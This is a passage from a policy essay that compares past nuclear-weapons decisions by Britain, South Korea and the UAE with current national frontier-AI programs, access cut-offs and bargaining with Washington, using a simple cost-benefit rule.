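On 8 January 1947 another committee, GEN 163, held its only meeting and authorised work on atomic weapons under special secrecy. The spending ministers were absent, which was no coincidence according to the History of Government blog. Parliament learned about the project in May 1948, but not how much it cost. When Churchill returned to office in 1951, he was amazed to find that Attlee's government had hidden a budget of £100 million.

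Britain had security reasons for its decision, although Bevin's line makes it look like a matter of prestige. No treaty committed the United States to defend Britain, the North Atlantic alliance was more than two years away, and the Soviet Union was known to want a bomb. The historian Margaret Gowing concluded that Britain had to make its own atomic deterrent if it wanted to be sure of having one. In the rule's terms, *p* was high and *L* was enormous. Ministers could also add some *V*, because they expected atomic research to help industry recover.

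The McMahon Act also reduced *P*. American officials complained that a British plant would be insecure, but they could no longer threaten to end nuclear cooperation, because Congress had already ended it. A patron that cuts off an ally completely loses much of its power to discourage that ally from building.

### How Britain regained cooperation

Britain exploded its first atomic bomb off the Australian coast on 3 October 1952. Ministers hoped this would impress Washington enough to restore the partnership. A month later the United States tested a vastly more powerful hydrogen device, and Britain was years behind again. Churchill's cabinet decided in July 1954 to build a hydrogen bomb too. The French writer Raymond Aron thought Britain was seeking a "certificate of grandeur", a modern equivalent of the fleets and colonies of the previous century.

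Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1957. Congress then amended the McMahon Act to let the United States exchange weapon designs and nuclear materials with allies, but only those that had already made "substantial progress" on weapons of their own. Britain was the only ally that met this condition. In July 1958 the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which allows these exchanges and remains in force.

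The lesson for AI needs qualifying because Britain wanted a bomb before the McMahon Act. In November 1945, Churchill told the Commons that he took a British bomb as already agreed, and nobody objected. GEN 75 approved a reactor to make plutonium the next month. The Act closed off the cheaper alternative of relying on a shared program, which probably hastened the decision to build a bomb, though no one can say by how much.

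Second, Britain's bomb alone did not restore nuclear cooperation with the United States. Americans had more use for allied scientists after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Even with that help, Britain waited eleven and a half years from its January 1947 decision to build a bomb until cooperation resumed.

Cooperation then made Britain dependent on the United States in a new way. Harold Macmillan's government arranged in 1960 to buy Skybolt, an American air-launched missile, but the Americans abandoned it in 1962. Macmillan secured Polaris submarine missiles instead. Britain still depends on American technical support for Polaris's successor, Trident, as Key points out in the New Statesman article *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*.

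### Britain's AI decisions since 2023

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government committed £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce, whose aims included sovereign capability in large AI models. The taskforce may be the closest British ministers have come to backing a frontier model. By the end of the year they had turned it into the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), whose job was to test models that others had built.

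Britain's record on compute is uneven. In August 2024 the new Labour government dropped £1.3 billion of computing projects, saying the Conservatives had announced them without setting aside the money. The largest was an £800 million exascale computer at Edinburgh, able to do a billion billion calculations a second. Ministers revived the Edinburgh project in June 2025 with up to £750 million. It was always meant for science in general, with AI as one of many uses.

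Britain's main instrument of AI policy is now the Sovereign AI Unit, which has £500 million and began investing in April 2026. The launch announcement from the technology department (DSIT), *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, compares the unit to a venture capital fund. The unit buys stakes in British startups, speeds up their visas and gives each of them up to a million chip-hours of computing, equivalent to running a thousand AI chips for about six weeks. The leading American companies train on clusters of a hundred thousand chips or more.

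One of the companies it supports, Cosine, is training a model called Lumen Sovereign from scratch on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol. BT, Lloyds and BAE Systems are among the firms helping to design it. Cosine calls it Britain's first sovereign frontier model, according to Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain's first sovereign frontier model* (2026), and aims to have it ready by the end of the year. Its priority uses include checking money-laundering alerts and reviewing legal documents on the customer's own machines, which banks and defence firms may well want. But Cosine has offered no evidence that the model will perform nearly as well as the best American ones. Until it does, Lumen belongs on the third rung of the ladder, with the smaller national models.

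Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, launched a £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan at London Tech Week in June. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*, written while Anthropic's models were still down, called the cut-off "the entire case for sovereign AI in a single event". The cut-off was a good argument for the plan, which had been launched before it happened and so cannot have been a response to it.

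The spending that followed the cut-off is smaller. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July and abolished Kendall's department, dividing its work among three others. In August the Treasury opened a £100 million scheme under which departments buy AI from British startups. The October budget added £80 million to that scheme and £60 million to the Sovereign AI Fund, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology trade association techUK. The same budget put more than £415 million into AI security, almost three times that £140 million, including £120 million for AISI. Ministers justified the security money by citing cyberattacks and biological threats. At most, the cut-off can explain a few hundred million pounds of new spending on British AI companies, none of it earmarked for a frontier model.

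### Did ministers consider a British frontier model?

Ministers have announced no decision for or against a national frontier AI program. Their statements suggest that they did not equate sovereignty with having one. ITPro's *The UK is in prime position to become a global leader* reported that Kendall told an audience sovereignty did not mean trying to "go it alone", because public services and the economy needed the best technology available. Her policy was to back a few parts of the AI industry in which Britain could become too important for others to exclude, a strategy Chatham House calls specialising.

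Kendall's essay *24 Months* sets out five priorities: compute and hardware, a British company worth a trillion pounds, government contracts for British firms, AI in every department, and stronger protection for domestic companies. Training a British frontier model is not among them. She warns that a country that cannot "run, evaluate and secure" advanced AI depends on others for part of its defence. A country can do all three with a model that someone else trained, provided it has a copy.

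In October the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the government, went further. In a letter to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, it warned that Britain could become a "high-value AI customer". CNA's *UK risks becoming 'AI customer' rather than creator, advisers warn* reports that the council wanted ministers to explore a publicly governed British model for researchers, startups and public services, while keeping access to the most advanced foreign systems. The council proposed this model as a supplement to American ones.

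The lack of a public decision on a frontier AI program does not prove that ministers never made one. The government kept its 1947 decision to build an atomic bomb secret for sixteen months. A frontier AI program would be much harder to keep secret, though, since it would need huge orders of chips from American companies and a great deal of electricity. Ministers more likely never got as far as a formal choice.

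### AISI as a source of bargaining power

Britain does have an asset that American companies and officials value in AISI, which has tested many leading models before release under voluntary arrangements with the developers. Its annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, which receives around $10 million, according to the Associated Press report in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

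Anthropic had worked with AISI on testing Fable 5, but that did not protect British users in June 2026. On 1 September the company released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only, and for the first time AISI missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

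Later that month the White House asked both companies to keep their newest models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. The news broke the same week Burnham was in New York promoting the institute as a leader in global AI safety. An American official told Politico that the models came from American companies and that the policy applied to every new frontier model.

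The White House reversed the block within about two weeks, according to British press reports relayed by Butcher (2026) in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. Later in October the British government announced in its budget up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic for a new biosecurity program. So expertise does seem to bring some benefit. But if American officials only wanted to look first, the block would have ended once they had finished, and British persuasion may have mattered little.

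AISI's access is also narrow. Specialists can examine a model for a few weeks, but British hospitals and banks gain no right to keep using it. AISI has no legal right to the models, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in its November report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company could choose not to sell there, and Washington could forbid it to comply.

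Anderson's warning of 1942 is a better guide to Britain's position now than the events of 1958, when Britain's own work earned it a partnership. AISI's staff stay expert by testing the newest models, so they would be much less worth consulting after a year without access. By 1958, Britain had a hydrogen bomb that it would keep even if the United States refused to cooperate, and withholding designs from Britain no longer protected much of a secret. The United States could also replace AISI's services for perhaps $70 million a year, the approximate difference between the two institutes' budgets, if it could hire the staff.

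### Restraint or incapacity

In 1947 Britain had scientists who had worked on the American bomb, including William Penney, who later led the British design team. They knew that a plutonium bomb would work, because one had destroyed Nagasaki. The hydrogen bomb set a new standard, but an atomic bomb could still destroy a city after 1952, so Britain's spending had bought a useful weapon even while Britain lagged.

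In 2026 Britain has a large pool of AI researchers, but some of the best work in London for Google DeepMind, an American-owned company. Britain imports its most advanced chips under rules that Washington sets. Its electricity is expensive, which Key identifies as a particular handicap for Britain. A model that matched the best of 2026 would soon be out of date.

By a rough calculation, Britain is making a far smaller effort now than it did then. The £100 million that Attlee's government hid was a little under 1 percent of one year's national income in the late 1940s. The same share today would be between £25 billion and £30 billion, roughly fifty times the Sovereign AI Unit's budget. Britain could raise that much if its government thought survival depended on it, as Attlee's did, but that would be less than a tenth of the $500 billion that the policy analyst Anton Leicht estimates a frontier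 laboratory built by a coalition of states would cost.

So Britain has not built alone mostly because it lacks the capacity. Under the rule, fear of losing access changes little when success is unlikely. Suppose, using invented values, that *L* = 100, *V* = 50, and Britain is certain to lose access, so that *p* = 1. If its chance of success is 0.8, as it might have been for the atomic bomb, the program is worth 0.8 × 150 = 120. At a chance of 0.05 it is worth 7.5, less than even the modest cost of 8 in the previous section's example. Britain's inaction is therefore almost no evidence of how much its ministers trust the United States.

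The word "restraint" better fits Britain's approach to working with other countries. Britain could have offered money, researchers and computing to a joint program, but ministers have not proposed one near that scale.

### A British program or a negotiated deal

The argument for building a national program rests on the failure of earlier American promises. Roosevelt's private understanding lapsed with his death, and Truman signed a communiqué and then interpreted it narrowly. Current agreements look no more reliable. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) notes that the Tech Prosperity Deal, a technology agreement between the two governments, is reportedly on hold. Britain has kept a digital services tax that Washington dislikes, and its ban on social media for under-16s drew a warning from the American embassy. Washington could make access to American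 models conditional on concessions in any of these disputes.

Building even a modest model would also give Britain a fallback that nobody else could switch off, which would lower *L*. That is a sound reason to pursue the third rung, but it does not justify a frontier program with a poor chance of success. A model several years behind the leaders would not win Britain an equivalent of the 1958 agreement.

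In the Substack essay *The Future's Not Set*, guywj proposes that middle powers pool what they hold in the AI supply chain and bargain for access together. The Netherlands would bring ASML, South Korea its memory chips, and Britain its talent and security expertise. If the coalition held, its members would avoid the cost of a joint laboratory, and if they later needed one, they would already be organised. guywj concedes that ASML has so far won Europe almost no leverage, because the United States can retaliate through defence, finance and trade. Britain's contribution would bring even less leverage, because American companies can hire British researchers without the government's permission.

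The terms Britain seeks matter as much as the decision to bargain. *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025), from the Bennett School, a Cambridge policy institute, criticises Britain's existing partnerships with technology companies because they buy access without building domestic capacity. It recommends knowledge transfer and joint development instead. The wartime merger supports that advice. Congress cancelled the partnership, but the British scientists came home knowing how to make a bomb, and the 1947 program depended on them. Placing British engineers on the teams that train frontier models would help Britain more in the long term than credits to use those models, because the engineers would keep what they had learned if the access stopped. Their knowledge would also raise *s*, whose low value now makes a British program a poor bet.

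American companies would be reluctant to grant such places, and American officials might forbid them, which suggests how valuable they are. A deal would also need to be backed by American law, as the 1958 agreement was, because a commerce secretary can withdraw a less formal promise by letter. Britain's best course is probably to seek such terms now, with other states where it can, and to keep a smaller national model running for work that cannot be interrupted.

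## South Korea: a protected ally under pressure from its protector

The United States lost most of its influence over Britain's nuclear choices when Congress ended cooperation in 1946, but it kept its influence over South Korea's. It signed a defence treaty with South Korea in 1953 and was still supplying troops, loans and reactors when President Park Chung-hee tried to build a bomb in the 1970s. It used some of this support as leverage to stop him. South Korea is now preparing a frontier AI program, and this time the United States sells the technology in question.

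### Park's bomb

In January 1968, North Korean commandos crossed the border and tried to kill Park in his residence. President Lyndon Johnson's envoy refused to promise automatic retaliation if it happened again. Two years later, Richard Nixon decided to withdraw an army division, about 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea, and his vice president told reporters that the rest would be gone within five years. Park had sent some 50,000 soldiers to fight alongside the Americans in Vietnam, and his government had assumed that this would keep American troops in Korea.

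Park then launched a secret weapons program, Project 890. Burr (2017), in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, cites the historian Se Young Jang, who calls the troop withdrawal a major catalyst for the decision. The United States did not reduce the number of nuclear weapons it kept in Korea during this period, but Park seems to have put more trust in the soldiers than in the weapons.

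Building a plutonium bomb requires a reprocessing plant, which chemically separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. South Korea ordered a small one from the French company Saint-Gobain. The Korean ambassador said it was too small for weapons. An American official replied that a year of uninterrupted operation would yield 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three Nagasaki-type bombs, which the ambassador conceded was a "devastating" point.

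American officials pieced together evidence of the program in late 1974. A report to Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, said that Park had ordered bombs to be ready by 1977 and estimated that South Korea could have one by 1980. Two months later, an intelligence study estimated that it could have one within ten years.

South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975, before its main confrontation with Washington. Canada was selling Seoul a reactor, and Canadian diplomats attributed the ratification largely to their own pressure. Ratification brought international inspections, but the treaty did not forbid reprocessing. That September, the acting foreign minister, Lho Shin-yong, told the Americans that the reprocessing plant was for study and that Japan, which had not yet joined the NPT, was doing the same.

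### The reactor loans

In October 1975 Seoul told Washington that it could not cancel the French contract for a reprocessing plant. *Korean Reprocessing* (Habib and Lord, 1975), a secret memorandum to Kissinger, set out options ranging from accepting the plant under extra inspections to asking France to call off the sale. It recommended warning Seoul that if it went ahead, it would lose $249 million in American export credits for the Kori-2 reactor. The United States would also refuse to let South Korea reprocess American fuel, and future nuclear cooperation would be in doubt.

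American plans for pressing South Korea specifically excluded threats to the security relationship. One good reason may have been that officials thought Park wanted a nuclear option partly because he doubted that the American defence commitment would last, and a threat to leave would have confirmed his doubt. Some later accounts based on interviews claim that American officials threatened the alliance anyway, and a British diplomatic note records the American ambassador saying he had orders to threaten to withdraw economic aid and the nuclear weapons stationed in Korea. Historians have not found an American document containing a clear threat to end the alliance.

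The loans mattered because South Korea was industrialising quickly and imported more than half of its energy, up from less than a tenth in 1960. It planned to meet the shortfall with nuclear power, and the United States dominated the market for reactors and their fuel. The campaigning magazine Multinational Monitor (1982) quoted a 1969 letter in which the president of Westinghouse thanked the Export-Import Bank, the American government's export lender, for helping it win Korea's first reactor order. In 1975, Washington could put pressure on South Korea by threatening to withhold the bank's credits.

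France gave in easily. Its representative at the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Americans that there was little money in reprocessing plants and France would not object to cancellation if Saint-Gobain recovered its costs. Park ended the French talks in January 1976 and suspended the weapons program that December, according to a CIA report described in Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*. History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* recounts that Kissinger agreed with Canada's foreign minister that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow".

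That was premature. Jimmy Carter took office in 1977 intending to withdraw all American ground troops from South Korea. Some weapons-related work continued, and the Nautilus Institute attributes this partly to his plan. Carter eventually dropped the plan. South Korean scientists were still carrying out undeclared plutonium experiments in the early 1980s.

Several terms of the rule changed in 1975 and 1976. The threat to the loans raised *P*, the penalty for going ahead. French and Canadian cooperation with Washington lowered *s*, the chance of success. Gerald Ford's administration reassured Park by shelving further troop cuts, which lowered *p*, the chance of abandonment. Solingen adds a domestic reason, that Park gave way to protect an economy built on exports. But he was already pursuing export-led growth when he started the program, so this explains its end better than its beginning.

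### Statistical evidence on guarantees and sanctions

Statistical studies compare many countries over many years, which can help separate causes that occur together in a single case. In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), Bleek and Lorber combined such an analysis with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s, and concluded that security guarantees make protected states significantly less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The political scientist Dan Reiter reached a similar conclusion in 2014. Both studies came after Potter's sceptical review.

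"Significantly" means that chance alone is unlikely to explain the pattern, not that the effect is large. The size of the effect is hard to estimate because so few states have ever started a weapons program, and reclassifying two or three of them could change an estimate considerably. South Korea shows how much classification matters, because starting a program in the early 1970s counts as evidence against security guarantees, while stopping it counts as evidence for them.

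The main objection is that protectors do not choose at random which states to guarantee. Many of America's allies were trading states with their own reasons to avoid a bomb, so a comparison that doesn't account for this will overstate the guarantee's effect. A comparison could also understate the effect, because countries that need a guarantee tend to have dangerous enemies and so more reason to want a bomb. Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as wealth, trade and the number of rivals, but not for a protector's private judgement about which allies were likely to stay non-nuclear.

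Phillips argues in a doctoral dissertation, *Securing guarantees*, that proliferation and security guarantees affect each other. A state that begins work on a bomb may get a firmer promise from its protector, as Park arguably did from Ford. *In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (Ladha 2017) points to Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which all went some way towards nuclear weapons despite American guarantees. These cases do not refute the average finding, but they suggest that a formal treaty matters less than how much the ally trusts it at the time.

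Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, found that since the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible, sanctions have deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programs but have not stopped programs already under way. Suppose ten governments are considering a bomb and the threat of sanctions deters eight. The other two start programs anyway and continue them after Washington imposes sanctions. A count of imposed sanctions would include only those two failures and miss the eight programs that the threat prevented.

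South Korea's program was already under way when pressure ended it, before that legislation had taken full effect. Park may not have expected the United States to threaten the loans. Habib and Lord thought he was counting on Washington to back down. A government that begins a program today knows the likely penalty, so it is probably more determined than Park was.

According to CNAS (2019), academic theory suggests that a threat of sanctions deters a state when the state believes the threat, when the sanctions would cost it more than the weapon is worth, and when it expects to avoid them by complying. The last condition held for Seoul, which could expect its reactor credits if it gave up the French reprocessing plant. That condition will be hard to meet for AI, because nobody has specified what a state would have to refrain from building.

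### Renewed support for a Korean bomb

North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006 and can now probably reach American cities with missiles. South Koreans therefore have to ask whether an American president would risk Los Angeles to protect Seoul. In a Chicago Council on Global Affairs survey published in early 2022, 71 percent of South Koreans favoured a national nuclear arsenal. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk-yeol said that South Korea might build its own weapons if the threat grew.

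Joe Biden and Yoon answered these doubts in April 2023 with the Washington Declaration. The United States agreed to consult Seoul on nuclear planning through a new joint group and to send nuclear-armed submarines to visit, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT. Seoul gave up talk of a bomb in return for a better guarantee, much as Phillips would expect. Majorities in later polls have continued to support a national arsenal, which suggests that the declaration reassured the government more than the public. Poll respondents also risk nothing by their answers, while a government that built a bomb would risk sanctions on one of the world's most trade-dependent economies.

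Burr cites South Korean estimates that the country could make a testable nuclear device in six to nine months. That ability gives South Korea more leverage with Washington, even without a decision to build one.

### Five teams and a 95 percent target

The government launched its AI competition, the Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project, in June 2025. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others can adapt. The project aimed to reach at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. Five teams won places, with support worth about 530 billion won ($390 million), mostly access to government-owned chips. The ministry planned to eliminate teams until two remained.

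Entrants had to train their models from scratch, so they could not adapt a foreign open-weight model, which is the second rung of the ladder. In January 2026 the science ministry removed Naver, which runs Korea's largest search engine, because its entry used a component trained by Alibaba, a Chinese company, to turn images and sound into a form the model could process. NC AI, an offshoot of a video game company, was eliminated in the same round because of its scores. The ministry later admitted a startup, Motif Technologies, as a fourth team.

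This rule does little to protect against a foreign cut-off, since Alibaba could not take back a component that Naver had already downloaded. It makes more sense as a way to teach Korean engineers every stage of the work, which raises *s* for a later program. It also preserves the prestige of a model that the government can call wholly Korean.

The ministry announced the second round of results on 18 August. It eliminated Motif, a startup that had done well on international benchmarks (Lee 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, expert judges for 35 and users for 25, according to the Taiwanese news report *韓國自主AI模型3團隊晉級 拚美中以外替代選項* (UDN). Motif had the best benchmark score but the lowest total. It filed an objection, and the ministry defended the weighting.

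| Team | Score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Result in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies (startup) | 47 | eliminated |
| Upstage (startup) | 37 | advanced |
| SK Telecom (mobile operator) | 35 | advanced |
| LG AI Research (laboratory of the LG group) | 31 | advanced |

*Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reported these scores, which come from an independent firm that combines many tests into one number. By this measure, the three remaining teams missed the target of 95 percent of the world's best score. Upstage's 37 would meet it only if no model anywhere had scored above 39, and Motif's had already scored 47. The surviving teams therefore reached at most 79 percent of the best score, and less if, as is nearly certain, some American model beat Motif's.

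The project did produce results. In August the ministry pointed out that only the United States, China and South Korea had models on the 2026 list of notable models from Epoch AI, an American research institute. It also said that Motif's model had the highest index score of any developed outside the United States and China. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, later credited the competition with helping a Korean model reach third place worldwide in the Artificial Analysis rankings. He may have meant Motif's model, which his ministry had eliminated from the competition.

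### A second program for the frontier

Ryu acknowledged in October that the gap with the leaders had widened since Anthropic announced Mythos in April, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*. The ministry will therefore continue the competition, with more emphasis on models for industry, and add a separate frontier program. The new program will start in March 2027 with a budget of 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), according to Lee (2026) in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. That budget is about nine times the original support for the competition.

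*Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the state will invest in return for equity and that participating companies must match its money. About 3.9 trillion won would go on 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips and the rest on training data. President Lee Jae-myung asked parliament for the money on 2 November and called a Korean model "a national strategic asset", according to The Straits Times' *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027*. Parliament is likely to approve the request because his party has a majority.

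If it goes ahead, this will fit the definition of a national frontier AI program better than anything Britain has funded, but it may not reach the frontier. Even with matching private money, the total would be around $7 billion, less than 2 percent of what Leicht thinks a coalition's frontier laboratory would cost. Officials also describe the goal inconsistently. The president promised "world-leading performance", but the ministry wants to compete with leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can already download for free. A Korean model that only matched them would be worth having for control, skills and suitability for Korean users, but it would add little raw capability.

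Two Korean academics have raised similar doubts. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University said the government needs to define its goal, because "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University said that if the frontier program succeeds, companies and public agencies will probably use its model instead of the competition's, so there may be little reason to pay for both.

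The rethink that led to South Korea's new program began before the June cut-off, which came just after the country had gained access to Mythos. In May and June the ministry was already discussing a larger investment with about ten experts from AI companies. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, announced a plan for more than 3.5 trillion won in July, and it grew to 4.7 trillion in the budget proposal. The cut-off may have helped to enlarge the program, but officials have mostly cited the pace of progress since April.

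### Washington as a seller

Washington wanted its allies to go without nuclear weapons and offered them protection instead, but it wants them to have AI and to buy it from American companies. In July 2025 Trump ordered the creation of an American AI Exports Program. Under the program, companies form consortia to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications, and the government supports the packages it selects with diplomacy and finance. One source of finance is the Export-Import Bank, whose reactor loans Washington used to put pressure on Seoul in 1975.

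An ally can satisfy this kind of pressure and still build its own AI. South Korea can run its hospitals on an American model while Upstage trains a Korean one, whereas in 1975 Park could not have kept both the French plant and the American credits. One stated aim of the American program is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries, and a Korean open-weight model that displaced a Chinese one would serve that aim too.

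American companies also have conflicting interests in Korean AI. A successful Korean model would take customers from OpenAI and Anthropic, but more than four-fifths of the frontier program's budget is for chips that Nvidia designs. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips to the Korean government and Korean companies. Washington could still block such sales through chip licensing, but that would reduce one American company's revenue to protect another's.

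There appears to be no public record of the United States asking Seoul to drop its own models. Critics of the project this autumn blamed the evaluation rules, the pace of progress abroad and the ministry's planning. Washington has pressed Seoul on related matters. In November 2025 the two governments agreed that South Korea's digital rules would not discriminate against American companies, and a requirement for ministries to use Korean models might violate that agreement. Such pressure reduces the home market for a Korean model, which lowers *V*, but it adds much less to *P* than the 1975 threats did.

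That could change if a Korean model became good enough at hacking to worry American officials, who banned foreigners from using Fable 5 over a weakness in its safeguards. Anyone, including North Korea, could use a Korean open-weight model with the same skills. Washington would then have a security reason to object, and its position would be much closer to the one it took on the French plant.

### Defence guarantees and the demand for AI

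Park's program began when his trust in American protection fell, but today's AI program has no obvious link to the alliance. President Lee presented AI spending as a way to raise the economy's growth potential. Bae gave cybersecurity as one reason, along with solving problems that humanity has been unable to solve. In a Facebook post quoted in The Korea Times' *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026), he also warned that the gap between countries with frontier AI and those without it could become much wider. A promise to defend South Korea from invasion does not address most of these concerns. It also does little for cybersecurity, since North Korean hackers have broken into South Korean networks despite the presence of American troops.

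An example with invented numbers illustrates how much difference a guarantee could make. The stronger state in the June cut-off example has *s* = 0.3 and *C* + *P* = 8. For a nuclear weapon, with *V* at zero, reassurance that brings *p* back down from 0.3 to 0.05 is enough to stop that state from building one.

For AI, suppose that losing access would cost the state 100, of which 30 is military and 70 is civilian, and that *V* is 20. With *p* at 0.3, the program is worth 0.3 × (30 + 20) = 15. A perfect defence guarantee might remove the whole military loss, but the value only falls to 0.3 × (21 + 20) = 12.3, and the state still builds. A perfect access guarantee also removes the civilian loss, so the value falls to 0.3 × 20 = 6 and the state stops. If *V* were above about 27, neither guarantee would be enough.

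A defence guarantee probably lowers the demand for frontier AI a little. South Korea has had one for more than seventy years and is about to fund a frontier program anyway. One country cannot prove the general point, and South Korea might have spent far more without protection, but there is little sign that the alliance has held back its AI plans.

### Memory chips as leverage

South Korea has bargaining power that it lacked in 1975, because Samsung and SK hynix are two of the world's three biggest makers of memory chips. The third is Micron, an American company. AI processors need stacks of very fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory, beside them so that they do not sit idle waiting for data. If South Korea stopped supplying this memory, Nvidia and its customers would struggle to replace it, because Micron could not quickly make up the difference.

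Using this leverage would hurt South Korea. Memory chips are among its most valuable exports, and a ban would hit its own companies first. It would also disrupt production of the Nvidia chips that the frontier program needs. The United States could respond with tariffs, or by restricting the American chipmaking equipment that Samsung and SK hynix use. In an extreme case, it could reconsider keeping troops in South Korea. Officials in Washington know this, so they would probably not believe a threat to cut off supply over lost access to a chatbot, though they might if the loss had shut down Korean banks.

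Park's experience in Vietnam shows the risk of relying on being useful to Washington. Nixon decided to withdraw a division from Korea even though Park had 50,000 soldiers in Vietnam. Seoul had treated its help as one side of a bargain, but Washington had never agreed to the terms. Memory chip exports could give Seoul more leverage, because companies in both countries would lose money from a rupture, but the June ban took no account of South Korea's place in the chip supply chain.

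The chips help more directly by bringing in money. President Lee's 2027 budget includes a 162.3 trillion won fund for growth industries, education and other purposes, financed mainly by extra tax revenue from the semiconductor boom, according to UA.News' *Lee Jae-myung pledges 21.3 trillion won for AI*, citing Channel NewsAsia. The frontier program would cost about 3 percent of that. A government with this much spare revenue can afford a program with a poor chance of success, and it needs a patron's loans less than Park did.

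Seoul may make the best use of its memory industry by promising stable chip supplies in return for the kind of written access agreement that Chatham House recommends. Seoul would give up little, since its companies want to sell the chips anyway.

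## The United Arab Emirates: giving up a capability in return for supply

In 1975 Washington had to threaten South Korea's reactor loans before Seoul gave up its reprocessing plant. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) made a similar trade in 2009 without being threatened. It renounced uranium enrichment and reprocessing in return for American cooperation on nuclear power, and bought its reactors from South Korea.

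Since 2023 the UAE has made another trade with Washington, over AI. Its leading AI company has dropped Chinese suppliers and received advanced American chips. Nuclear power and AI are both valuable to the civilian economy, so the two trades are a good test of whether a state can get a technology's economic benefits while forgoing the sensitive part of it.

### The 2009 agreement

The UAE was running short of electricity. Its officials estimated that generating capacity would have to grow from 16 gigawatts to 40 by 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2010 report *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*. They thought the country had too little natural gas to do this, and that burning more oil at home would cost it export income. They expected solar and wind to supply only 6 or 7 percent of peak demand, even with aggressive development.

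In 2008 the UAE government announced that it would buy nuclear fuel abroad instead of making its own. NucNet reported that Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, called this "a powerful and timely model for the world and the region". The UAE signed a 123 agreement, named after the section of the US Atomic Energy Act that requires one for significant nuclear trade, with George W. Bush's administration in January 2009. It renegotiated the agreement with Barack Obama's administration and brought it into force that December.

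The U.S. government's *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009), which Obama sent to Congress, turned the Emirati policy into a legal obligation. No American partner had accepted such an obligation in this type of agreement before. If the UAE breaks it, the United States can end cooperation, demand the return of what it has supplied and terminate the agreement with 90 days' notice. The UAE also accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency wider access, and passed a national law against enrichment and reprocessing.

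Washington promised less. It agreed to "endeavor to take such actions as are necessary and feasible" to keep nuclear fuel flowing, but did not guarantee supply. The UAE could accept this because companies in several countries sell reactor fuel. It also chose its own reactor builder, the Korea Electric Power Corporation, which won the contract for four reactors. South Korea's export bank agreed to supply $10 billion of the financing.

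In 2009 the UAE gave up very little that it already had. It had no enrichment plant and no nuclear material under international inspection, so its promise seems to reflect a lack of capability more than restraint. But the promise binds later governments, which might have more engineers and more reason to want a bomb. It reassured many members of Congress, although others worried that sensitive goods would pass through Emirati ports to Iran. Congress later worried that AI chips would pass through the UAE to China.

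### Separating electricity from the bomb

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and weapons typically use about 90 percent. The same enrichment plant can produce both reactor fuel and weapons-grade uranium. A country that imports finished fuel can generate electricity for decades without an enrichment plant. Without one, it cannot enrich the fuel further, and without a reprocessing plant, it cannot extract the plutonium from its used fuel.

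A ban on all enrichment is much stronger than a cap on the enrichment level, because most of the work of making bomb-grade uranium is done at low levels. Making one kilogram of 90 percent uranium takes about 193 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, if the waste still contains 0.3 percent uranium-235. About 143 of those units go into reaching 4 percent, because more than 200 kilograms of natural uranium must first be reduced to about 27 kilograms of reactor-grade material. A state that makes its own reactor fuel can therefore do about three-quarters of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb while staying within the civilian range. At 20 percent, it has done about 92 percent of the work.

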